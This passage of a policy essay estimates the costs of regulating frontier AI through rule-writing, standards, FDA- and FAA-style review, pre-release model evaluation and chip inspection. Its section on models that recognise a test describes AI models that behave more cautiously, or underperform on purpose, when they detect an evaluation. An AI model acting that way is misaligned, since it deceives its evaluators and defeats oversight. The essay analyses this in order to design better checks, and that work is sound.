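An AI body could copy this arrangement only if national authorities had enough AI specialists to lend. If 200 specialists each gave a tenth of their year, the total would be only 20 staff-years, or about $4.8 million at the NRC's rate. But governments would have to employ those specialists for the rest of the year, and few have a body like AISI to do it.

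### Europe's code of practice and its late standards

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It requires companies whose general-purpose models may carry systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The code falls somewhere between a rule and a standard, since it describes how a company can show that it has met a duty created by the Act. A company that doesn't follow the code has to prove compliance in other ways, and the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* warns that this may be more burdensome.

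The EU AI Office set up four working groups to draft the first General-Purpose AI Code. Their chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, rather than the Office's own officials or the developers. The European Commission describes these chairs and vice-chairs as independent experts selected through an open call. They had backgrounds in computer science, AI governance and law, according to IEU Monitoring's *Meet the Chairs leading the development of the first General-Purpose AI Code* (2024).

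The process began on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. The chairs had almost 430 consultation responses to consider. They published a first draft on 14 November, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. They had only five weeks between the first two drafts, so they concentrated on clarifying the text and filling in essential details.

Participants could answer polls during meetings, submit questions through a form, fill in a questionnaire or ask to speak. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting. If each of the four groups held the three meetings the Commission planned, there were 120 speaking slots for about 1,000 participants.

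The code was due on 2 May 2025, a timetable that IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* called very ambitious. After criticism of the third draft, the process paused and consultations with providers followed. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, ten weeks late, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. The code took a little over nine months, compared with an average of four years for the American rules that GAO studied. That comparison somewhat overstates the code's speed, because the legislature had already fought over the underlying duties while writing the Act.

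A lack of time and agreement seems to have hindered the drafting more than a lack of money. More funding could have paid for more help with reading comments, and perhaps another round of meetings, but it could not have made companies and their critics agree on the third draft.

Under the same Act, the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, and their procedure probably explains much of the delay. National standards bodies send experts to a committee, which looks for consensus. Member countries then comment and vote on its drafts, and each round can take months. The subject was also difficult, because engineers have much less experience measuring whether a hiring system threatens someone's rights than whether a brake works.

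Money probably mattered here too, since most of the experts do this work around a job and would get more done if somebody paid them to draft full time. But a larger budget doesn't shorten a voting period or supply a measurement method that nobody has invented. The code moved faster largely because a few chairs could settle the wording without waiting for every participant to agree.

### How quickly the text goes out of date

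For both functions, the cost depends on how many topics there are and how often somebody has to rewrite the text on each. A version of the earlier cost formula shows this:

C = F + (T × W) ÷ L

F is again the fixed cost, T is the number of topics, W is the cost of writing or rewriting the text on one topic, and L is the number of years a text stays usable. Suppose an agency covers 20 topics at $1.5 million each. If each text lasts ten years, the writing costs $3 million a year. If each lasts one year, it costs $30 million a year, even if industry spending hasn't risen.

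Nuclear power is near the slow end. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* describes the licensing rule that the NRC adopted in March 2026 as the first new framework since 1989 and the first major update to reactor licensing standards since 1956. The rule took nearly six years and dozens of public meetings, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. An agency can take six years to write a rule that may stay in use for thirty. If a rule on chatbots took that long and came out today, work on it would have begun two years before ChatGPT was released.

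The nuclear rule also shows that the work of writing a rule depends little on how many firms use it. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2024) estimated that the new framework would save the agency and the applicant a combined $28 million to $35 million even if only one company ever applied under it. Each further applicant would increase the savings, but the NRC wouldn't have to write the rule again.

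ICAO has taken on new topics without a matching increase in its budget. Its budget document lists nine developments between 2001 and 2023 that changed what states expect of it, including the overhaul of aviation security after 2001, cyberattacks, carbon offsetting, the pandemic, drones and interference with satellite navigation. Over several budget periods, member states held their contributions flat without adjusting for inflation. ICAO says it has lost expertise in aircraft noise standards and accident investigation as a result, and that a shortage of technical expertise has affected the progress of its panels. It put the full cost of its plans for 2026 to 2028 at C$703.5 million, nearly twice the budget it received. ICAO had reason to overstate its needs because it was asking for money, but the new topics are real.

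ICAO's list averages about one new topic every two and a half years. Frontier AI may produce new topics considerably faster. AISI estimates that open models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones, so a standard that assumes only a few companies have a certain ability could be wrong before a process as fast as the EU's had finished. A larger drafting budget would then help little, because the standard would already be out of date when it was published.

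Industry spending can also shorten a text's useful life. The AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). As developers buy more compute, more models cross that threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier, and officials have to decide whether to move it. If a tenfold rise in industry spending halved the life of every text, the cost of writing would double, for an elasticity of about 0.3. That is far from proportional, but the estimate depends on a guess about how much spending shortens a text's life.

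Agencies can slow this ageing by putting the lasting decision in the rule and the details that will soon be outdated in the standard. A ban on giving untrained people serious help with biological weapons could stand for many years while a committee replaces the test questions every six months. Standard-setting therefore costs more than rule-writing over time, even though each revision costs less than a major rule.

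In an emergency, American agencies can also publish a rule without first asking for comments. GAO found that agencies had justified about 71% of the major interim final rules it examined from January 2013 to January 2025 on grounds such as a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This shortcut saves months, but the rule takes effect before outsiders can point out mistakes.

### Who supplies the expertise

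Critics object that these arrangements are cheap only because industry supplies much of the expertise, and that industry shapes the result in return. This can happen even when the experts are honest. An expert employed by Larch knows Larch's systems best, so the tests she thinks of are the ones Larch already runs, and she may sincerely believe that a stricter test would be impractical.

People from companies, universities and public interest groups can join European AI standards committees, but their employers generally have to pay for their time. A company the size of Anthropic can send someone to years of meetings much more easily than a charity with six employees can. Open membership therefore does little to balance a committee that doesn't pay its members.

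The EU's code had a wider mix of participants, including developers, industry associations, academics and civil society groups. But the European Commission also mentions separate workshops for developers alongside the working groups, and the last consultations before the final text were with developers. The timing alone doesn't show whether they weakened the code or corrected parts that wouldn't have worked.

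Aviation relies fairly openly on industry. Airbus and Boeing were among those that made commitments at ICAO's first high-level fundraising event in 2025, according to Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief*. This reliance may do less harm than it seems to, because a crash is bad for the company that built the plane. AI developers also share some interests with the public, such as preventing theft of their models' weights. Their interests diverge more from the public's when a committee sets the pass mark for a test that could delay a release.

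Keeping firms off the committee that sets a standard doesn't remove all their influence over it. No bank has a seat on the Basel Committee, yet the standards it agreed in 2004 let large banks use their own risk models to work out how much capital they needed. Although supervisors made the decision, the banks had much of the data and modelling skill.

The other remedy is to pay independent experts to write the drafts, as the EU partly did with its chairs. Companies can still submit evidence and criticise the drafts. Publishing each draft also lets outsiders see what changed after the companies commented.

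Suppose a standards committee has 20 experts who each work a quarter of their time, with one full-time official to support them. At the NRC's rate, the public would pay $238,000 a year for the official if employers paid the experts, or about $1.4 million if it paid for everyone. For 20 topics with one committee each, the total would be roughly $5 million or $29 million a year.

Independence makes standard-setting about six times as expensive in this example, and AI specialists may cost much more than the NRC's rate. Even if the experts cost three times that rate, the 20 committees would cost about $76 million a year, less than one day of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The cost would rise with the number of committees and specialists' pay, but a larger training run wouldn't by itself require another expert.

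Experts may also not know what the newest models can do, however much they are paid. A committee that has never had access to Larch 4 would have to write its test from published research and whatever Larch chose to disclose.

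## Review of submitted documents, test results and models

Reviewers have access to the model, unlike a standards committee. By the time Larch Systems submits Larch 4, it has already paid for the experiments and written the safety report, so the agency pays mainly for staff time to assess them. That time depends far more on how many files there are and how difficult they are than on what Larch spent on chips.

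Review is this cheap only if the law requires the applicant to prove its case and the agency judges that case itself. American drug regulation comes close to meeting both conditions, but in aircraft certification the agency no longer does all the judging itself.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inadequate, the side with the burden of proof loses. If the agency had to prove that Larch 4 was dangerous to stop its release, it would need its own biologists, test tasks and computing time for every model, and Larch would do best by investigating as little as possible. A missing experiment counts against Larch if Larch has to prove that the model is safe enough. A reviewer can point out in one sentence that nobody tested the model with its safeguards switched off. Larch may then have to spend a million dollars on the experiment, while the agency may need a day to read the results.

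The reviewer can also stop at the first serious flaw, so a bad file may take less time to review than a good one. Larch, however, has to get every part of the argument right.

Reviewers still have to check that Larch reported its results honestly, but they can do much of this by rerunning a small random sample. Suppose Larch submits 100 test results and has falsified ten of them. If the agency picks 20 at random after the file arrives and reruns them, it has a 90% chance of finding at least one false result. If Larch submits 1,000 results and has falsified 100, rerunning 20 still gives the agency an 88% chance, so a file ten times as long needs hardly any more checking.

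Rerunning a random sample of tests is a poor way to catch a rare lie. If one of 100 results is false, rerunning 20 will miss it four times out of five, and the false result might be the one about biological weapons. It makes sense for reviewers to rerun the most important tests every time and sample the others.

### What drug review costs

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, usually through clinical trials. The company runs the trials and the FDA judges the results. If the results are inconclusive, the company can't sell the drug.

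In the 2024 fiscal year, reviewing 76 applications for novel drugs cost $290.4 million, an average of $3.8 million each, according to the FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The agency aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review, for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition, in six. It has never tracked the cost of priority reviews separately, so it assumes that they cost 1.67 times as much as standard reviews, the ratio of ten months to six. On that assumption, a standard review cost about $2.8 million and a priority review about $4.7 million.

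The applicant pays $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data, at the rate for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The fee is due on submission, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page.

Developing the drug costs far more. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* covers 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median direct cost was $150 million. Including the cost of failed drugs and of tying up investors' money for years raises the median to $708 million and the mean to $1.31 billion. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates a mean direct cost of $172.7 million, which rises to $879.3 million when failures and capital are included.

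| Item | Cost | Share of the $708 million median |
|---|---|---|
| Standard review | $2.8 million | 0.4% |
| Application fee | $4.6 million | 0.6% |
| Priority review | $4.7 million | 0.7% |
| FDA's whole drug review programme, divided by the 76 novel applications | $23 million | 3.3% |

The last row is an upper limit, because reviews of novel applications made up only about a sixth of the programme's cost in 2024. The rest went to other work, such as assessing planned trials, reviewing changes to approved drugs, inspecting sites before approval and writing policy. In 2025 the programme cost $1.76 billion and used 5,153 staff-years, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

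Low cost alone doesn't show that review can stay cheap as an industry grows, since a constant 0.4% would still mean an elasticity of 1. The evidence is patchy but suggests that review costs grow more slowly than that. Sertkaya and colleagues found that drug companies raised their research spending from 11.9% of sales in 2008 to 17.7% in 2019. The FDA's estimate for a standard review was about $4 million when it set its 2017 fee, according to the trade association RAPS, and $2.8 million for 2024. These estimates vary considerably. In 2023 total review costs were the second highest since 2009, although the number of reviews had dropped sharply, according to Citeline's *US FDA’s New Voucher Fee Reveals Standard, Priority Review Cost Spike*. The two estimates therefore don't establish that reviews have become cheaper, but they would be surprising if the cost of a review rose in step with research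 spending.

The programme's total cost rose by 17% between 2021 and 2025, while the number of applications, counted in full fees, fell by a fifth. Pay rises explain some of the increase. Legislators can also make a review agency grow even when it receives fewer submissions. The 2022 law that renewed the fees provided for 352 new positions to handle work that the law added or expanded.

Companies paid 77% of the programme's costs in 2025. About a fifth of that money comes from fees on new applications, and the rest comes from an annual charge on drugs already on the market. The annual charge steadies the agency's income. In 2024, application fees were 25% below the FDA's estimate, partly because waivers and exemptions vary, but the annual charges covered almost all of the shortfall. An AI agency funded only by release fees could run short of money if two developers postponed their models.

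The fees would be trivial for frontier developers. If five companies each submitted three models a year and paid the drug fee for each one, the agency would collect $69 million a year. Anthropic spent as much as one of those fees on compute about every hour in the third quarter of 2026.

### Aircraft makers that judge their own designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also requires manufacturers to show that their aircraft meet its rules, but it lets them do much of the judging. The US Department of Transportation divides certification into four stages: establishing which rules apply, planning, analysis and testing, and the final decision. The FAA delegates about 94% of the work in the analysis and testing stage. Under its organization designation authorization programme, employees of manufacturers such as Boeing check compliance on the FAA's behalf. The equivalent in drug review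 would be for a company's own staff to decide whether most of its trial results were good enough, and for the FDA to sign the approval at the end.

Delegation dates from the 1920s, and Congress has repeatedly expanded it since creating the FAA in 1958, according to *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*. It came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, as Good Morning America reported. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

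Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, defended delegation before a Senate subcommittee on 27 March 2019. He testified that without it the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year, according to AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019) and the trade publication AIN (2019). The FAA had 44,000 employees and a budget of $17 billion at the time, as Senator Susan Collins noted in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2021). Ending delegation would therefore have required 23% more staff and 11% more money. The part of the agency that certifies aircraft would have had to grow by a much larger proportion, because so many of the existing staff direct air traffic.

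Elwell was arguing against the change, so he had a reason to choose a high estimate. But his figure is close to the cost of the FDA's entire drug review programme, which suggests that it is a plausible cost for reviewing a complicated industry without delegation. The cost depends on how many designs and modifications need checking, so Boeing could double its spending on factories without increasing it.

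An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had too small a part in certifying it, to assess Boeing's work independently. In its final report in September 2020, a House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the agency's oversight had been grossly insufficient. According to AIN, the Transportation Department's inspector general told the Senate in 2019 that delegation was essential, but that his office's studies had found weaknesses in how the FAA managed it.

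At the hearing where Collins spoke, Senator Jack Reed summarised a New York Times investigation which reported that FAA managers had based decisions on Boeing's deadlines and budget, and that the agency's engineers had little power when they raised concerns. Stephen Dickson, who took over from Elwell, conceded that the process could improve but told the House committee that the system "is not broken".

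Extra money would have solved only some of these problems. More FAA engineers might have noticed how much depended on MCAS, but they would have helped less if Boeing withheld information from them or if their managers sided with the company.

An agency can also delegate selectively. The FAA already considers whether a design has novel features and whether adequate standards exist before it decides how much of the review to do itself. If costs were proportional, taking back a tenth of the delegated work would require about 1,000 people and $180 million a year. To choose which tenth, the FAA would still rely partly on the manufacturer's account of what is new, and its reviewers can't ask to keep the work on a feature they haven't heard of.

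Selective delegation looks less promising for frontier AI than for aircraft. Most of a new aircraft consists of parts that engineers have used for decades, so a regulator can let the manufacturer review the seats and the wheel brakes. When a developer releases a model with abilities that no earlier model had, much of the safety argument may be new, and an agency should be most reluctant to delegate the review of those new parts.

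### What an AI reviewer does with a model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed making these evaluations compulsory for the most capable models. Developers would publish their safety frameworks and reports on how they test for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control over a model, and AI that speeds up its own development. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards, and assess the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

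A model's test score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after a mistake. Reviewers have to experiment with different scaffolding, because a weak setup could make a dangerous model look harmless. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it got a correct answer by trying every possibility, or a wrong one because the question was faulty.

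The written part of the file also has weaknesses. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) points out that the developer would write both the framework and the report and decide what to redact as a trade secret. The plan adds a yearly audit, but the auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework, and the company would choose and pay the auditor. Khan suggests that developers also file a confidential, unredacted copy so that officials can check whether the public version is complete. This fix is cheap and would also have been useful to the FAA.

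She also questions why private assessors should do so much of the work. Governments usually use them when officials can't handle the number of assessments. With about five frontier developers, officials could do the assessments themselves, which might be faster to arrange and would avoid having a company pay its own assessor.

CAISI has an operating budget of about $15 million for this and its other duties. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, arrives at that figure by adding a $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do all of it.

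| Part of the $84 million budget | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and tracking AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Compute, contractors, overheads, leadership and support staff | about $32 million |

The institute was arguing for a bigger budget, so its total may be too high, but the breakdown is still informative. At its figure of about $350,000 per employee, including overheads, developing tests and standards takes some 70 people and running tests takes about 39. The budget sets compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, which is only about $6 million. Khan likewise expects expert staff and secure computing facilities to be harder to obtain than raw compute.

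### When the reviewers run out of time

OpenAI's plan would give CAISI a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Even if CAISI finished on time, it could only recommend changes, not block the release, though the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Khan concludes that the check constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out, so it is weakest when CAISI has the most evaluations to do.

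Suppose five developers each submit three models a year, an evaluation occupies one team for six weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks after submission. One team working 48 weeks a year can evaluate eight of the 15 models, and the other seven are released unchecked. Two teams can evaluate 16 models a year, but they can still miss deadlines when submissions arrive together. If three developers submit in the same week, both teams are busy until week six, so the third model is released in week eight although its evaluation can't be finished before week twelve.

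A third team would solve the problem, but the three teams together would then have nothing to evaluate for more than a third of the year. They could use that time to build new tests. CAISI therefore has to staff for its busiest weeks rather than the yearly average, and developers influence which weeks those are. Khan's alternative is to give CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline. In this example, a four-week extension would let two teams finish all three evaluations.

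The default also affects who wants the reviewers to have enough money. A drug company can't sell its product until the FDA approves it. The FDA commits to deciding 90% of priority applications within six months, but a drug whose review runs late stays off the market. Delays cost the company revenue, so the industry has an interest in paying fees that speed up the work. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer would lose nothing if CAISI were short of staff, and might gain.

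The argument for automatic release is that an underfunded or obstructive agency could otherwise hold up useful products indefinitely, and that one government office shouldn't have the power to decide what the public may use. Liability and bad publicity would still discourage recklessness. Those pressures may be enough for most harms, but they would come too late if a released model had already helped someone start an epidemic. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed the opposite default. Its plan, modelled on the FAA, would let the government block or reverse a release after failed tests. The FAA's history is also a reason to be careful about who carries out those tests.

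### Building tests that are hard enough

Most of the cost of review scales with the number of submissions, but the tests also have to become harder as models become more capable. The Institute for Progress expects that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so the engineers who built it can move on to other work. That looks optimistic for tests of how much a model can do by itself.

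METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on software and research tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Its main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 it warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours because few of its tasks were long enough. It had a similar problem with newer models in June. Its tests therefore can't reliably distinguish a model that manages two days of work from one that manages two months.

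Longer tasks are expensive because somebody has to do them. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, three people attempt each one to provide a human baseline, each attempt takes 16 hours, and their time costs $150 an hour:

100 × 3 × 16 × $150 = $720,000

With tasks of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, the cost is $7.2 million, nearly half of CAISI's operating budget. With tasks of 1,600 hours, it is $72 million. If the length of task that models could handle doubled every four months, it would grow tenfold in a little over 13 months.

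This can change the elasticity of the whole function. Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year on review, including $720,000 on baselines, and each tenfold rise in industry spending lets models do tasks ten times as long. If nothing else changes, the first tenfold rise increases the agency's bill to $16.5 million, an elasticity of about 0.2. The second increases it to $81 million, an elasticity of about 0.7 over that step. The link between spending and task length is an assumption, and better training methods could lengthen the tasks models can do even if spending stayed flat.

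The agency can save money by using fewer tasks, but its estimates will be less precise. When a model succeeds half the time, the standard error of its success rate is about 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 10 points with 25, so a quarter of the money buys an estimate half as precise. That may be good enough to tell whether a model is anywhere near a danger threshold. Several countries could also share one set of tasks, since the baselines cost the same however many models they test.

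Some tests don't need a human baseline. If a rule forbids releasing any model that can break into a particular kind of computer network unaided, reviewers only need to check whether Larch 4 can do it. They still need specialists to build a realistic network, and they may need a harder one next year.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. An agency can hire 300 people to work at the same time, but a task that takes one person 1,600 hours still takes about 40 working weeks, and the models that prompted it may be obsolete before the human baseline is ready. When tasks get too long, reviewers will probably have to break them into pieces or judge a model from its record in real use.

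Keeping test questions secret adds to the expense. A developer that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them, and when reviewers test a model on the developer's own servers, the questions may end up in the developer's logs. Running the model on government computers prevents this, but then the government has to protect the weights, which is one reason CAISI would need secure facilities.

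### Models that recognise a test

A submission is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would after release. Drug trials often don't tell patients and doctors who has received the real drug, because that knowledge could affect the results, but the drug itself acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. A language model might detect that a task is suspiciously tidy, or that the company in it doesn't exist, and act more cautiously than it would with a real user. It might also perform worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities.

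Regulators have already dealt with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The cars passed in the laboratory, and researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently under test without its developer intending it, so even an honest company could submit a misleading result.

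A pass is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 10% chance that Larch 4 is dangerous. Their test catches 90% of dangerous models that don't recognise it. Safe models always pass, and so do dangerous models that recognise the test.

| Dangerous models that recognise the test | Chance that Larch 4 is dangerous after it passes one test | After it passes ten independent tests |
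|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | practically zero |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If half of dangerous models recognise the test and pass it every time, nine more rounds of testing reduce the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous from 5.8% to only 5.3%. A review agency with ten times the budget would therefore learn almost nothing more by repeating the same tests. Extra rounds would help more than this if models sometimes fail to recognise a test, and less if models get better at recognising tests as they become more capable.

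Reviewers can verify some parts of a submission more reliably than others. They can check chip purchases, access rules and security arrangements without the model's cooperation, and they can test filters that sit outside the model by feeding them dangerous text directly. Larch could also argue that the model can't do serious harm even if it tries, but reviewers would then need to know that the model wasn't hiding its abilities. They might find out by training it further on similar tasks, which requires deeper access than a supervised connection provides.

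More realistic tests would also help. Reviewers could base them on records of ordinary use or run them inside a working copy of a company's systems. But every improvement in realism costs money, and the lack of any mention of a test in the model's output doesn't prove that the improvement worked.

Review can generally cost a small fraction of what the industry spends, and its cost needn't grow in proportion, as long as applicants have to prove their case, officials judge the evidence themselves and a missed deadline doesn't count as approval. The main exception is building harder tests, which costs more as models become more capable.

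When passing a test is little evidence of how a model will behave after release, the agency has to obtain better evidence elsewhere, which is likely to cost more than reviewing what the developer submits. It needs inspectors on the premises, perhaps including evaluators who work inside the company, to see how the developer trained and tested its model. It has to monitor models in real use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's exhaust, to catch those that behave well only under test. Someone also has to research how to tell whether a model has recognised a test, which requires legal access to the model or compute of their own.

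## On-site inspection

A reviewer who doubts a safety report needs evidence that the developer didn't select, and an inspector can collect it on site. Inspectors can't open every rack in a data centre, so the cost of inspection depends mainly on how many items they have to check and how often they have to visit. They also need permission from the firm and its government, and a bigger budget won't get them in if either refuses.

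### How many chips to check

Suppose Larch Systems declares N chips, but D of the entries on its list are false because those chips are elsewhere. Inspectors pick n entries at random and look for each chip. They miss the fraud only if their sample includes no false entries.

The first false entry escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the sample comes from the other N − 1 entries, so the second escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on for all D of them. The chance β of missing the whole fraud is the product of these D terms. The terms are nearly equal, so it is reasonable to use the average denominator, N − (D − 1)/2, in each of them:

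β ≈ (1 − n ÷ (N − (D − 1)/2))^D

Taking the D-th root of both sides and rearranging gives the sample size:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

For 100 chips with five false entries and a 5% chance of missing all five, the fifth root of 0.05 is about 0.549. This makes n equal to 0.451 × 98, which rounds up to 45. The table gives the sample sizes needed for the same 95% chance of detection with longer lists.

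| Chips on the list | False entries | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 (5%) | 45 |
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | about 300 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 (0.1%) | about 3,000 |

If cheating is worthwhile only when Larch diverts a twentieth of its chips, inspectors never need to sample more than 59 chips. But if a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips however many Larch owns, inspectors must sample ten times as many chips when Larch owns ten times as many. The elasticity is close to zero in the first case and 1 in the second.

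It is unclear which case fits frontier AI. A developer that wants to beat its rivals in secret needs a sizable share of the industry's compute, because the rivals' training runs keep growing. Someone who only wants a model that can help make a biological weapon may need a fixed amount of compute, or less over time as chips and training methods improve. If the number of chips a violator needed fell from 10,000 to 5,000 while the total stock grew from one million to ten million, the sample inspectors had to check would grow from 300 to about 6,000, an elasticity of 1.3 with respect to the stock.

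Even then, inspection would cost little. If it takes ten minutes to find a chip and read its serial number, checking 6,000 chips would take 1,000 hours and cost $158,000 at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate.

An inspector can confirm that a chip is present by checking its serial number, but needs logs and an engineer to find out what it computed last month. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments keep nuclear material in peaceful use, has a similar problem with used reactor fuel, because someone could remove part of an item's contents and leave the rest. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists better detection of these "partial defects" among the 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside help.

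Travel may well cost more than looking at chips. If Larch's chips are spread across 100 data centres of equal size, a random sample of 300 will include chips from about 95 of them. Visiting only ten sites and checking 30 chips at each would cost less, but Larch might do all its cheating at one of the other 90. Inspectors have to visit 95 sites to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad one among 100. The number of visits therefore rises in proportion to the number of sites if Larch can commit the violation at just one.

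### Sites missing from the list

Inspectors draw their sample from the list of declared chips, so it can't include undeclared ones. If Larch bought extra chips and stored them in a warehouse without declaring them, inspectors could find every declared chip in its place and still miss the extra ones.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material for years, but inspectors discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded by drawing up the additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places.

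The protocol helps, but establishing that a country has no secret sites is still hard. At the end of 2024, according to the IAEA, 137 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance the agency uses to check nuclear material. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these countries. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

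The cost of searching for undeclared sites, unlike that of checking declared ones, depends on how many places could hide a data centre and what traces a data centre leaves. Ten thousand modern chips with their cooling might draw 20 megawatts, roughly as much as a large factory, so electricity records and satellite images can narrow the search. Chip sellers' records are probably even more useful, although they show how many chips are missing but not where they are.

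### Random visits and penalties

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game, in which a firm decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides when to look, each without knowing the other's choice. One lesson is that predictable visits are nearly useless. If the inspectors come in the first week of January every year, Larch can start its eleven-week undeclared training run the following week and finish it months before they return.

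If inspectors pick their weeks at random, the sampling formula applies again, with the 52 weeks of the year as the list and Larch's eleven weeks as the false entries. Four random visits have a 63% chance of at least one falling during the run, and twelve have a 96% chance. These figures assume that an inspector on site in the right week always notices the run, which is optimistic.

Growth in the industry can weaken this method. A run that takes eleven weeks on 10,000 chips might take about one week on 110,000. To have a 95% chance of being on site during that week, inspectors would have to be there for 50 weeks of the year, which is close to a permanent presence.

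Inspectors don't always need such a high chance of detection, because the penalty also matters. Suppose Larch gains G if it cheats successfully and pays a penalty P if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability q. Cheating loses money on average when:

q > G ÷ (G + P)

If the gain from cheating is $100 million and the penalty is $900 million, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the industry grows until cheating is worth $1 billion but the penalty stays the same, the necessary chance rises to 53%. If the penalty also rises tenfold, 10% is still enough. Legislators can therefore save inspectors a good deal of work by tying penalties to a firm's revenue. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, annualized, the maximum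 fine would be about $2 billion.

Fines can only partly replace visits. A company can't pay more than it owns, courts hesitate to impose ruinous penalties, and a developer that expects a secret model to give it a decisive lead might accept almost any fine. Fines are even less of a deterrent when a government runs the secret project itself.

The threat of inspection also has to remain credible when everyone seems to be behaving well. Suppose a visit costs $50,000 and would prevent $50 million of harm if Larch were cheating. The visit is worth making only if the chance that Larch is cheating is above one in a thousand. If both sides decide afresh each time, Larch ends up cheating at about that rate, and a larger fine leads to fewer visits but no less cheating. An agency can do better by committing in advance to visits just frequent enough to make cheating unprofitable. This is a reason to fix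 inspection budgets for several years, since legislators will be tempted to cut them whenever inspectors find nothing.

### The IAEA's flat budget

The IAEA is the closest thing to a long-running test of whether an inspectorate can keep up with a growing industry on a flat budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The budget is unchanged from 2025 in nominal terms. The IAEA had first proposed an increase in line with inflation, but member states cut that proposal by 3.8% a year. If prices rise by 3.8% in each of the two years, the same budget will buy about 7% less in 2027 than in 2025.

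The IAEA's regular budget has grown by roughly a quarter since the mid-2010s, when it was about €350 million, but prices in the euro area have risen by about as much. Meanwhile, 20 more countries joined the agency in ten years, bringing the total to 180, and the amount of material and number of facilities under safeguards reached record highs.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Dividing the verification budget by 3,000 gives about €57,000 per activity. The inspection alone costs less than this, because the budget also pays for laboratory analysis, equipment and the assessment of each country's nuclear programme.

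The IAEA says in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* that its safeguards department has remained effective despite a growing workload and strained budgets. The claim deserves some caution because the department was judging itself. The document was also an appeal to donors, so the department had a reason to stress how much more money it needed.

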